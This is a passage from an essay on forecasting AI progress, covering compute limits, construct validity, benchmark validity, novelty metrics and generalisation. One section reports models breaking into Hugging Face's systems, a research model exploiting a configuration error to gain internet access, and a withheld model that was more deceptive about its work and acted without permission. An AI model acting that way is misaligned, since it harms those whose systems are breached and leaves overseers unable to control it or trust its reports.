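Some forecasters give a date. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. A good argument for such a date starts from how developers divide their compute. Suppose that training by trial and reward takes 1% of a developer's compute and grows tenfold each year, while total compute triples. This training's share rises to 3%, 11% and 37% over three years. In the fourth year it would need 123% of the total, so its growth has to slow before then. After that it can grow only about as fast as total compute. If much of the recent acceleration came from this kind of training, progress should slow too. The forecast in *METR time horizons now 10x/year* is based on similar reasoning.

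The usual reply is that AI systems will speed up AI research, so better algorithms will make up for slower growth in compute. Suppose half of current progress comes from more compute and half from better algorithms. If the growth of compute fell by half, algorithmic progress would have to be 1.5 times as fast to keep the total rate the same.

Whether AI can do that depends on how much of the research it can speed up. If it makes half of the work ten times as fast and doesn't change the other half, the whole takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast, which would be enough. If it makes only a fifth of the work ten times as fast, research goes only about 1.2 times as fast, and progress slows. The part that AI can't speed up may well be the experiments, because they need the same scarce chips.

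InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for its ability to accelerate AI development. This makes the reply more plausible, but the rating doesn't measure how much faster research has become. The disagreement is mostly about how large the speed-up is and how much a lack of compute limits research. Neither side can settle it with a curve of benchmark scores.

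### Pauses and withheld models

Published scores can also flatten because developers stop training or hold back models they have trained. OpenAI did both in 2026. In July, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI also said that stronger security had delayed frontier research.

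In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

These pauses were too short to explain a long plateau. If time horizons double every four months, a two-week halt in progress leaves the horizon about 8% shorter than it would have been. METR's measurements are far too imprecise to detect that difference. A delay to the largest run could matter more, since its effects might not appear until months later.

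Withholding a model can have a larger effect on published scores. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was also more deceptive about what it had done and more likely to act without permission, and OpenAI withheld it. Someone who followed only OpenAI's public flagship models would have seen no progress between GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, although a more capable model existed for at least part of that time.

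According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. InfoCity reports gains over GPT-6 Astra of 9% on a test of scientific work and 6.2% on a test of professional tasks. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index is now 173, compared with 156 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. These results show no sign of a plateau, but a few weeks of data are too little to tell whether progress has slowed slightly since October.

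The gap between public and private models may be growing. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a report published on 24 November. According to Exame's account of the report, Anthropic and OpenAI's next models surpass every released system in mathematics, science and AI research but are harder to control. Some employees want to keep such models inside the companies, and others want to stop training more advanced ones. Neither company has adopted these measures as a general policy, but Anthropic said it had delayed a stage of pre-training to improve security.

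Outsiders can't check most of these insiders' claims. Exame does mention one public result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician produced with help from a research version of Claude. The communities around Lean, a system for checking proofs by computer, said they had verified it.

Two days before Mills's report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until developers have reliable ways to control them. If the companies agreed to one, published scores could level off for years because of the agreement. A forecast of a plateau would then match the scores, even if the next training run would have produced a much more capable model.

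## Why abstract descriptions resist testing

People can measure curves and resources, but a claim that language models aren't creative is harder to test. It may be true and important, but to forecast with it, we have to work out what a system without creativity will fail to do, and we can't get that from the word "creative" alone. Psychologists have dealt with the same problem for much longer, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly either.

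### Constructs and operational definitions

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out how psychologists can study constructs. A construct is an abstract quality, such as anxiety or creativity, that people can't observe directly and have to infer from behaviour.

An operational definition of a concept states what procedure and result will count as showing it. A researcher might define an animal's hunger as the number of hours since it last ate. Anyone can check that, but a theorist who thinks of hunger as the body's need for food won't accept it, because an animal that has been running needs more food than one that has been asleep. Similarly, "a system is creative if readers rate its stories above the average published story" is easy to test, but many people will say it isn't what they meant by creativity.

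Cronbach and Meehl propose keeping the broader construct but tying it to observations through predictions about how people with the quality will probably act in certain situations. Some predictions can link one construct to another, but at least some must concern things that people can observe. Construct validity is how well a test measures the construct it is said to measure, and the evidence for it is how accurate these predictions are.

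### Four kinds of validity in one test

Suppose a psychologist writes a questionnaire to measure how prone students are to anxiety. Its content validity depends on whether the questions cover the situations that make students anxious. If all the questions are about exams, the questionnaire will miss students who panic in crowds.

A questionnaire's predictive validity is how well its scores predict some later result. In Cronbach and Meehl's imagined example, the scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation could be useful even if nobody knows the reason for it. But it doesn't establish that the questionnaire measures anxiety, because the most ambitious students might also sweat the most.

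The psychologist therefore compares the questionnaire with other measures. Its scores correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense each person is. Psychologists now call this agreement between different measures of the same construct convergent validity. The scores' correlations with social class and career aims are close to zero, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Psychologists call this lack of correlation with measures of other things discriminant validity.

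Cronbach and Meehl also give an example in which creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores reflects something other than creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that calls for an inventive solution, then perhaps 36% or more of the variation reflects creativity, which would put the true share between 36% and 84%. Even the lower figure is tentative, since performance on both the test and the puzzle might depend on something else, such as patience.

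### Why "creative" predicts nothing by itself

Some descriptions of AI are hard to test because they are compatible with every possible result. Sarkar (2023), in *Exploring Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Creativity of Knowledge Work*, summarises a common view of this kind. On this view, a sentence repeated from the training data isn't creative because it isn't new, an old idea in new words isn't creative because the idea came from the data, and an idea that is new, surprising and valuable still isn't creative because the model has no intentions. Each verdict is defensible, but together they cover everything a model could produce, so nobody can use the view to predict that a model will fail to prove a theorem or design a drug.

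The standard can also rise after a success. Suppose a critic says in January that no language model will ever write a publishable short story. A magazine publishes one in June, and the critic replies that real creativity takes a novel. Sarkar suggests that whole communities also tend to stop regarding a kind of work as creative once machines can do it cheaply. For example, a scribe's copy of a manuscript once had its own value, but we treat printed copies as the same work. The critic may have learned something about short stories and can reasonably revise the concept of creativity. But the January claim was wrong, and the claim about novels is a new one that needs its own test.

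Another difficulty is that "creative" may describe how someone made a thing, while most tests examine only the thing. Sarkar gives the example of quicksort and mergesort, which are different inventions but turn the same jumbled list into the same ordered list, so nobody can tell from the result which one a computer used. A claim about process becomes testable when two processes behave differently on some input. A simple version of quicksort becomes very slow when the list is already in order, and mergesort doesn't. Someone who says that a model recalls answers instead of reasoning should likewise name a problem on which recall would fail.

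Finally, a text can be new at one level of abstraction and old at another. Suppose a model writes a play about two lovers from feuding families in a mining colony on Mars. The sentences are new, but the plot is that of Romeo and Juliet, and the letters are the usual alphabet. Whether the model "only repeats its training data" depends on which level the speaker means. Sarkar points out that the level that matters also varies by field. Changing one line of a Wordsworth poem makes it a different poem, but restating a known scientific result in new words adds nothing to science. Anyone who measures the overlap between a model's output and its training data also has to choose a level.

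### How often AI benchmarks define what they measure

Benchmarks for reasoning, safety or understanding also rely on constructs. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how carefully researchers define and justify these constructs. Of 46,114 papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, 2,189 mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. An AI model screened out papers that didn't fit, leaving 522, and 29 experts reviewed these by hand and kept 445. For each one, a reviewer answered 21 questions about the benchmark's purpose, tasks and scoring, and the claims based on it.

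Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of the quality they were meant to measure, but the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested. So about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition, 37% had a contested one and 22% had none. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

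Bean and colleagues give the example of a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. The question-setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from the competition's questions wouldn't predict how well models handle larger numbers. Bean and colleagues think GSM8K, a popular set of word problems, is a generally valid test of primary-school mathematics. But its problems also require reading comprehension, and it is less clear what a score means when people cite it as evidence of logical reasoning.

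The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers separately coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that it is hard to define when a definition counts as "contested". The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes too far in arguing that this lack of validation makes many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading", because a test can be sound even if its designers never defended it. But inferring a missing ability from a low score requires evidence that the test measures that ability, and the papers introducing nearly half of these benchmarks provided none.

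### Inferring abilities from scores

Ryan Kearns, who also worked on the review, tried to measure construct validity directly in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. He used the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. He began with a standard model from psychology:

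x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one AI model's 19 scores, and f lists that model's levels of a few hidden abilities. L gives the weight of each ability in each task, and e is the error, which includes effects specific to one task, such as odd wording. A program chooses the weights that best reproduce the correlations between task scores.

With this approach, one dominant ability accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. An earlier study of similar data had called such a factor "Artificial General Ability". Kearns argues that it mostly stands in for the number of parameters, since it rose with model size (R² = 0.47). He therefore let size influence the abilities and replaced the straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. The dominant ability then split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. He links them roughly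 to simple parsing, intuition about meaning, and reasoning over several steps.

Kearns concludes that including size showed the general ability to be an illusion, but his results suggest that it split up mainly because of the assumed shape of the curve. When he used the S-shaped curve without size, he got almost the same split, with 41%, 37% and 14%.

He also tested whether the abilities he inferred could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method that also infers abilities from scores. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. The approach is promising, but the data don't show whether these models have one broad ability or several narrower ones.

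If it's true that language models are good at reasoning but lack creativity, tests of the two should give different results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checks, across 56 benchmarks, whether tests of similar concepts agree and whether tests of different concepts can be distinguished. It finds that such checks can expose substantial problems in individual benchmarks. But its checks don't account for a general ability that may raise scores on all the benchmarks, so even this larger comparison leaves Kearns's question open.

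### Whether to drop claims that have no test

One response is to exclude a claim from forecasting until someone attaches a test to it. Some psychologists in the 1950s took a similar view of their own field. Cronbach and Meehl quote Anne Anastasi, who wrote that claiming a test measures anything beyond the specific result it predicts is "pure speculation". The case for requiring a test is strong in forecasting, where the purpose is to predict what will happen. If "AI lacks creativity" is compatible with AI curing cancer and with AI never writing a good limerick, it gives a forecaster no reason to expect one over the other.

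The opposing view is that a quality can be real and important even if every test of it is partial. Cronbach and Meehl's example is temperature. People began with the vague idea that some things feel hotter than others. They then found that a column of mercury expands when things feel hotter, that different observers get the same reading, and that samples of the same material melt at nearly the same reading. Later, the theory of moving particles explained these findings. People came to trust the thermometer because its readings matched their sense of heat, and eventually they trusted it more than that sense. If scientists had insisted on a perfect test at the beginning, they would have discarded a good concept.

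Narrow definitions also have a practical drawback. A counsellor needs to know how an anxious student will cope with situations nobody has studied, and a correlation with sweaty palms helps little unless it reflects something more general. Similarly, people who ask about the limits of AI mostly want to know about work that no benchmark covers.

Comparing creativity to temperature makes it seem easier to test than it is, though. Long before thermometers, people who called something hot made predictions anyone could check, such as that it would burn a hand or melt wax. The concept survived because such predictions kept coming true and new instruments agreed with one another. Cronbach and Meehl say that someone whose test repeatedly gives negative results can't keep claiming that it reflects the construct, and that explaining the failures away doesn't count as validation.

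The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about research and the other is about forecasting. Researchers have good reason to keep studying creativity with imperfect tests, but the word is of no use in a forecast unless it rules out at least one result.

### Sarkar's argument that creativity is not in the object

Sarkar argues that creativity can't be measured by examining an object, because it may be a property of a process, an author or a viewer. If he is right, testing would be even harder.

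Sarkar's examples come mostly from art. Some conceptual artists write instructions for a work and leave other people to carry them out, so the creative part is the procedure. In 1917 Marcel Duchamp signed a porcelain urinal and submitted it to an exhibition, and it became one of the most influential works of modern art. An ordinary urinal of the same design would have looked the same, so his choice and the discussion around it made it art. Audiences matter too, because readers can find different meanings in the same words. Sarkar concludes that communities of makers and audiences decide what counts as creative, and that they keep changing their minds.

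He adds that copyright law shows the problem with measuring originality from the object alone. US courts have compared songs by their written notes, and in one case jurors weren't allowed to judge similarity by listening to the original recording. One project generated every possible ten-note melody by computer and released them all to the public. If originality depended only on whether the same notes had appeared before, nobody could write an original ten-note melody again.

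The Duchamp example shows that creativity, as people use the word, isn't always a property of the object. If it were, two identical urinals would have to be equally creative. Creativity may still be measurable, because researchers can observe processes, authors and audiences to some extent. They can record how a system reached its answer, or test whether judges agree about a work when they don't know who made it. The price of a house also depends on buyers as well as the building, yet people routinely measure and forecast house prices.

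Sarkar's argument also makes creativity a weaker basis for forecasting AI's limits. If a community can refuse to call a model creative whatever it produces, then "AI will never be creative" could come true without limiting what AI can do. A model might write a novel that people love, while critics credit whoever wrote the prompt. The disagreement about credit would be real, but it wouldn't show a limit on how good AI-written novels can be. This distinction matters even more outside art, because whether a proof is valid or a drug works doesn't depend on who gets the credit.

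### When tests agree, and when one fails

No single test captures a construct, so the best evidence comes from several tests with different weaknesses. Cronbach and Meehl say that successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour are stronger evidence than predictions about similar ones, because it is harder to find another explanation that fits them all.

Passing several tests can be much weaker evidence of creativity if the tests share a flaw. Suppose that a creative system passes a certain test 80% of the time and an uncreative one passes it 30% of the time, perhaps by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. If a system seemed equally likely to be creative or uncreative beforehand, one pass raises the probability that it is creative to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. Three passes on tests with independent flaws raise it to 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.3³), or about 95%. But if all three tests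 have the same flaw, and a system that exploits it once will pass every time, the probability stays at 73%. Three benchmarks made up of mathematics problems with short, checkable answers may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

A failed prediction is hard to interpret. According to Cronbach and Meehl, the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have been badly run. Suppose someone predicts that language models will fail a creativity test because they only remix their training data, and a model passes. The model may do more than remix, remixing may be enough for creativity, the test may measure something other than creativity, or the answers may have been in the training data.

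Which of these to blame depends on how well each has done before. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a child who scores 135 on an intelligence test while three teachers complain about how stupid he is. Psychologists first validated such tests against teachers' opinions, but the tests have since built up enough support that a psychologist would now look for another explanation for the teachers' view, such as the child's personality or study habits. Few AI tests have a record like that. Errors in the answer key turned out to explain a good part of models' repeated failures on certain FrontierMath problems, although it had been reasonable to suspect the models.

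This can be abused, because someone attached to a claim can blame the test every time. As a safeguard, Cronbach and Meehl require anyone who changes the theory or the test after a failure to check the new version against fresh data. A critic who decides that a model passed only because the creativity test was too easy should describe a harder test and predict the result before anyone runs it.

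## Remixing: can recombination of training data be measured?

The claim that language models only remix their training data is often the first step of an argument about what they will never do:

1. Language models only recombine material from their training data.
2. Recombination cannot produce results of a certain kind, K.
3. So language models will never produce results of kind K.

K might be great novels or new scientific theories. The conclusion follows from the premises only if "recombine" means the same thing in both, and it is hard to find a meaning that makes both plausible.

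### Copied passages and reused words

The blog post *What does it mean that AI is “remixing existing work”?* calls the remixing claim unverifiable because nobody says how large the pieces are. If a model took a sentence each from Dickens, Shakespeare and Twain, we might agree that it was regurgitating, but if it took one word from each, it would just be using English.

Fixing the size of the pieces makes the first premise testable, but it also makes one premise or the other hard to defend. If "recombine" means stitching together copied passages, the second premise looks reasonable, since pasting together paragraphs from old papers is unlikely to prove a new theorem. But the first premise is then false of much that models write. The post cites a study in which a little over 1% of a model's output repeated its training data word for word. Removing duplicate texts from the data cut that share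 by a factor of ten. The rate could be very different for other models, but it would have to be far higher for the premise to hold.

If "recombine" instead means reusing words, ideas and methods, the first premise may be true, but it is also true of much human work. Mathematicians mostly prove new theorems by combining definitions and techniques they learned from others, so the second premise loses its support. The number of possible combinations is also huge. Someone who knows 10,000 techniques can choose three of them in about 167 billion ways, most of which nobody has tried. A defender of the argument can reply that people do more than recombine, but then has to explain what else they do and how a test would detect it.

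### Counting shared runs of words

Researchers usually measure copying with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. They take every run of, say, five words in a text and look for it in the training data. Suppose the training data consists of two sentences:

- The old man sold his boat to pay for the funeral.
- At the end of the day, we all went home.

A model then writes two sentences of its own:

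- To cover the burial, the elderly man parted with his vessel.
- At the end of the day, lobsters outvoted the bishop.

The sentence about the burial scores 100% new because none of its seven five-word runs is in the training data, although it only paraphrases the sentence about the funeral. The sentence about lobsters scores 67% new because two of its six runs ("at the end of the" and "the end of the day") are in the data, although nothing there resembles its idea.

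The result also depends on n. If an English text were compared with a real training set, nearly all of its individual words would count as copied, and nearly all of its twenty-word runs would count as new.

### The Creativity Index

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, combine several lengths in one measure, the Creativity Index. For each length L from 5 to 12, they calculate u(L), the share of a text's words that don't belong to any matching run of L or more words. They then add up the eight shares:

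Creativity Index = u(5) + u(6) + … + u(12)

In the lobster sentence, the first six of the ten words form a matching run, so u(5) and u(6) are both 0.4. No run longer than six words matches, so the other six values are 1 and the index is 6.8. The paraphrase scores 8, the maximum.

DJ Search, the program that finds the matches, doesn't check every possible run. It looks up words 1–5 of the lobster sentence, which match, and then words 1–6, which also match. Words 1–7 don't, so longer runs starting at word 1 can't match either. The program then drops the first word and tries words 2–7, then 3–7, then 4–8, and so on. This takes 8 lookups, compared with 21 for checking every run of five or more words. For a text of 256 words, it needs at most 512 lookups instead of about 32,000.

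Lu and colleagues also used a version that accepts near-verbatim matches. It represents the meaning of each word as a list of numbers and pairs each content word in one run of words with the most similar word in the other. Two runs match if the paired words are similar enough on average in both directions. This version would probably match "the elderly man parted with his vessel" to "the old man sold his boat".

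The study compared human and machine writing against RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents. The human texts were 100 passages each from novels, poems and famous speeches. Five models, including ChatGPT and LLaMA 2 Chat, wrote texts from the same kinds of opening lines. Counting only verbatim matches, the human texts' average creativity index was 52% higher than the models' for novels, 31% higher for poems and 115% higher for speeches. Including near-verbatim matches widened the gap for novels to about 103%. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference.

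The poems and speeches were already on the web, so they would have matched copies of themselves and scored zero. Lu and colleagues therefore removed documents that copied, quoted or cited these works. The novels are the cleanest comparison because they came out after the collection's cutoff date and needed no such filtering.

These results are good evidence that the models, which are now several years old, used more stock phrases than professional writers did, but much weaker evidence that they wrote by a different kind of process. *The Hunger Games* scored 35% higher than *Twilight*, and that difference doesn't show that only one of the two authors was remixing. Classic novels scored 22% higher than young adult fiction, perhaps partly because web pages rarely use old-fashioned English.

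Whether a text counts as remixed depends on how long a copied run must be. Lu and colleagues chose lengths of 5 to 12 words because, in most texts by people or models, nearly every word belonged to a five-word run already on the web, and hardly any belonged to a twelve-word run found there. A five-word threshold would therefore class nearly all of the professional novelists' prose as remixing, while a twelve-word threshold would class hardly any of the models' text that way.

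Newer models are harder to test this way. GPT-4's training data included private texts and web pages newer than RedPajama, so Lu and colleagues compared its writing with text from three other models instead. The index for human writing was 30% higher than for GPT-4's. This shows that GPT-4's writing resembles other language models' text more than novelists' writing does, but not that GPT-4 copies its training data.

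### Scoring novelty and quality together

Random words would get a very high Creativity Index. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, deal with this by combining originality with quality:

novelty = 2oq / (o + q)

Here o is the share of a text's n-grams that are not in the training data, and q is a quality score between 0 and 1. The combined score is the harmonic mean of o and q, which is low if either is low. Gibberish with o = 1 and q = 0 scores 0, and so does a perfect poem copied word for word, with o = 0 and q = 1. An ordinary average would give both 0.5.

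They tested models from two families, OLMo and Pythia, whose training data is public, so they could search the texts the models had learned from. Each model answered 250 prompts on each of three tasks: finishing a children's story, writing a line of poetry to instructions, and solving a practical problem with unlikely objects. GPT-4o graded the quality of the answers, and its grades agreed only moderately with people's (correlations of 0.53 to 0.62).

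The table shows results for the OLMo models on two of the tasks. The reference answers came with each set of prompts, and "new runs" are five-word sequences that are not in the training data.

| Source of the text | Poetry: quality | Poetry: new runs | Tool use: quality | Tool use: new runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 0.63 | 35.8% | 0.91 | 60.1% |
| OLMo-1B | 0.40 | 32.4% | 0.28 | 50.5% |
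| OLMo-7B | 0.39 | 41.3% | 0.46 | 52.0% |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 0.62 | 70.5% | 0.62 | 55.9% |

OLMo-7B has about seven times as many parameters as OLMo-1B. On tool use, the larger model's answers were much better, but the share of new runs barely rose. On poetry, quality stayed about the same and the share rose. Larger models usually had higher novelty scores overall, mostly because their answers were better.

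The models that had only been pre-trained generally scored below the reference answers. Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that models write less novel text than people, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the reference stories, so the comparison on that task was between models. The reference poems came from websites, and some may be in the training data, which would make them look copied. That could help explain why OLMo-7B-Instruct scored higher than they did.

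OLMo-7B-Instruct is OLMo-7B after post-training, often called alignment. On all three tasks, alignment raised both quality and the share of new runs. Lu and colleagues found instead that alignment lowered the Creativity Index by 30% on average across three model families, one of which was OLMo, or by 9% when they counted near-verbatim matches. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they searched the models' own training data, while Lu and colleagues searched a general web collection. The kinds of text also differed, since one study used paragraphs of fiction and the other included single lines of poetry. Padmakumar and colleagues compared only one model before and after alignment, so it remains unclear whether alignment makes models more or less original.

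Padmakumar and colleagues also tried to make the output of finished models more novel. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less probable words more often, steadily increased the share of new runs of words, but novelty rose and then fell as the text stopped making sense. Showing OLMo-7B examples of novel answers slightly increased novelty on poetry and tool use.

Another method, denial prompting, lists the concepts in the model's last answer and forbids it to use them again. On stories, this raised the share of six-word sequences that were new from 68% to 73% but lowered quality from 0.85 to 0.74. On tool use, it reduced novelty. A better model helped much more than a better prompt. But the largest model in the study had only 12 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence of how much further novelty could rise. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original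 And High-Quality Output* is a later revision of the paper.

### What overlap cannot settle

An exact measurement requires the training data, which the developers of the leading models mostly keep private. If a model copied a sentence from a private document, a search of the public web wouldn't find the source, so the sentence would look new. A match doesn't prove copying either, because a common phrase could have come from any of thousands of documents or from none of them.

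In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether unusual wording is a good sign of creativity. They asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions from stories by people and models. An expression counted as creative if it made sense, fitted its context and seemed original.

The writers were more likely to judge an expression creative if its wording was more unusual, but they judged only about 9% of the most unusual quarter creative, compared with 7% of all expressions. One unusual phrase, from GPT-5, described a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs", which didn't fit its context. A quarter of the creative expressions had less unusual wording than average. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which a writer praised for its emotional foreshadowing.

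Unusual wording also doesn't show whether a model borrowed its idea. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) comes closer to testing this by comparing meanings. It represents passages as points in a space where similar meanings are close together, measures the distance from a model's text to the nearest passage in the training data, and compares that with the same distance for human writing. In tests on the SmolLM models, whose training data is public, smaller models often produced more novel text than larger ones, and training to follow instructions increased novelty by more than a change of style could explain.

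Padmakumar and colleagues found that larger models were more novel, but their measure, unlike this one, gave credit for quality. Small models may be further from their training data partly because they make more mistakes. Comparing meanings can also miss borrowed ideas. A play that moved Romeo and Juliet to Mars might be far from every passage of Shakespeare and still have his plot.

### A limit set by the concepts in the data

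The essay *Good Bings copy, great Bings steal* mostly rejects the remix argument but looks for its best version. A language model represents texts as points in a space with many dimensions. The convex hull of the training texts is the region containing every weighted average of their points. If models could only fill in gaps between their training texts, they could never produce anything outside this hull, whereas people perhaps could.

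This is more precise than "only remix", but it puts the boundary in the wrong place, because some remixes lie outside the hull. Suppose a model has learned from three tunes: one slow and quiet, one fast and quiet, and one slow and loud. A fast, loud tune lies outside their hull, because no weighted average of the three is both as fast and as loud. Yet it only recombines a tempo and a volume already in the data. The hull also depends on how the model represents texts, which changes with training. In the discussion below the essay, its author mentions a finding by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that most machine-learning systems already work outside the hull of their data.

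The essay's example of new knowledge is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But nobody knows whether such a proof would lie inside the hull, so a proof produced by a model wouldn't refute the claim.

A more testable version, with concepts in place of the hull, would be that a model can combine the concepts in its training data in any way but can't form a concept that the data lacks. This avoids the dilemma, because it allows models to reuse ideas freely and defines K as results that require a missing concept. It also separates models from people, who must have formed new concepts at some point, or there would be none to learn.

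To test this, researchers could train models of several sizes on text with negative numbers removed, including debts, temperatures below zero and anything else that would reveal the idea. They would then give the models problems that are very hard to solve without negative numbers, and equally hard problems that need only new combinations of familiar concepts. A second set of models, trained on the full text, would show whether models can solve the problems when their training data includes negative numbers.

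The remix view would gain support if models of every size in the first set solved the familiar-concept problems but never came up with an equivalent of negative numbers, even with many attempts and feedback. The support would be stronger if the same happened with several other missing concepts, and if people who had never met those concepts sometimes worked them out. A single success by a model would refute the remix view, provided no trace of the concept remained in its training data.

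People who claim that models only remix their training data would also have to agree in advance not to count a model's own graded attempts as training data. Otherwise, if a model invented negative numbers during training, they could say it had only remixed its training data.

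## Generalisation: new examples, new kinds of task and the problem of defining "new"

People who expect AI to hit a limit often say that language models don't generalise. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) informally defines generalisation as the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from those a system has encountered before. But any question that isn't an exact copy of something in the training data differs from it in some way, and a model may handle one kind of difference and fail with another. Anyone who claims that models do or don't generalise therefore has to specify which kind of difference they mean.

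### Four kinds of difference

Suppose developers train a model on ten thousand questions about railway timetables. Testers could then give it:

- a new item of a familiar kind, such as the usual question about a timetable it hasn't seen
- an altered version of a familiar item, such as a training question with different station names and an irrelevant sentence about the buffet car
- a new combination of known parts, such as a Sunday journey with a change of trains, when the training questions covered Sundays and changes but never both together
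- a new kind of task, such as writing a timetable that keeps two trains from meeting on a single track

Chollet calls success on a new item local generalisation. In his terms, broad generalisation means handling unforeseen tasks across one wide area, such as driving, and extreme generalisation means handling unforeseen tasks that could come from almost any area.

He also distinguishes what is new to the system from what is new to its developer. If an engineer adds a rule to the harness for trains that run past midnight, the system can answer questions about them without having seen any such questions before. But the engineer did the generalising, so the success is little evidence of how the system would handle a problem nobody foresaw.

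The same question can also change category. Once developers add a few thousand single-track problems to the training data, the next single-track problem is only a new example of a familiar kind of task. People who can't see the training data often can't tell which category a test belongs to.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Some people try to define "new" with geometry. They say that neural networks can interpolate, filling in gaps between training examples, but can't extrapolate beyond them. The usual precise definition again uses the convex hull. A new point counts as interpolation if it falls inside the hull of the training points and as extrapolation if it falls outside.

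In one dimension, this matches the everyday meaning. Suppose the training data contains 99 train journeys, each described only by its length, and a hundredth comes from the same source. Each of the hundred is equally likely to be the longest or the shortest, so the new one has a 2% chance of falling outside the range of the others.

With 100 unrelated measurements of each journey, the chance that the new journey is within the range on all of them is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Even if it is within every range, it may be outside the hull, which is smaller than the box formed by the 100 ranges.

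More data hardly helps. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point will almost certainly be outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds roughly

N = 2^(d/2) / d

For 100 dimensions, this is about 11 trillion points, and for 200 it is about 6 × 10²⁷. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that this is because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape is close to its boundary. In 100 dimensions, for example, more than 99% of a ball's volume is in the outer 5% of its radius.

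Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. They used a trained network to convert each photograph in CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, into 512 numbers. When they kept only 10 of these numbers, 92% of the test photographs were inside the hull of the 50,000 training photographs. With 20 numbers the share was 21%, and with 30 it was zero. Yet networks classify such photographs very well. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that today's models are already extrapolating and that whether a point is inside the hull doesn't indicate how well a model will handle it.

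This refutes the claim that neural networks can't extrapolate, if "extrapolate" means going outside the convex hull of the training data. It doesn't show that they can handle new kinds of task, because under this definition even an ordinary new photograph of a cat counts as extrapolation. The definition can also conflict with common sense in low dimensions. If all the training points are on a circle, a new point on the circle between two close neighbours is outside the hull, so it counts as extrapolation.

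A critic could instead argue from distance, saying that models may fail when a case is far enough away. *Over-parameterization* (2022) found that test images were outside the hull even in 64 dimensions, but called the extent of the extrapolation "significant yet limited". The critic would have to say how far is far enough and by what measure, and there is no obvious way to measure how far single-track scheduling is from reading a timetable.

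### Intelligence as efficiency, and ARC-AGI-1

Chollet instead designed tasks that nobody could prepare for. He argues that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. If one student learns to read timetables from three examples and another needs ten thousand, they may get the same mark, but the first learned far more efficiently. Chollet defines intelligence as this efficiency in acquiring skills, taking account of what the learner already knew, how much experience it had, and how varied and difficult the tasks are. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this, but accepts that learning efficiently is one sign of it, which may be enough for a forecaster.

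His benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. Each puzzle has a different rule, and solving it requires no language or facts about the world, only ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

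The table gives the main scores on this benchmark and its two successors. The scores come from different private test sets and harnesses, so small differences between them mean little.

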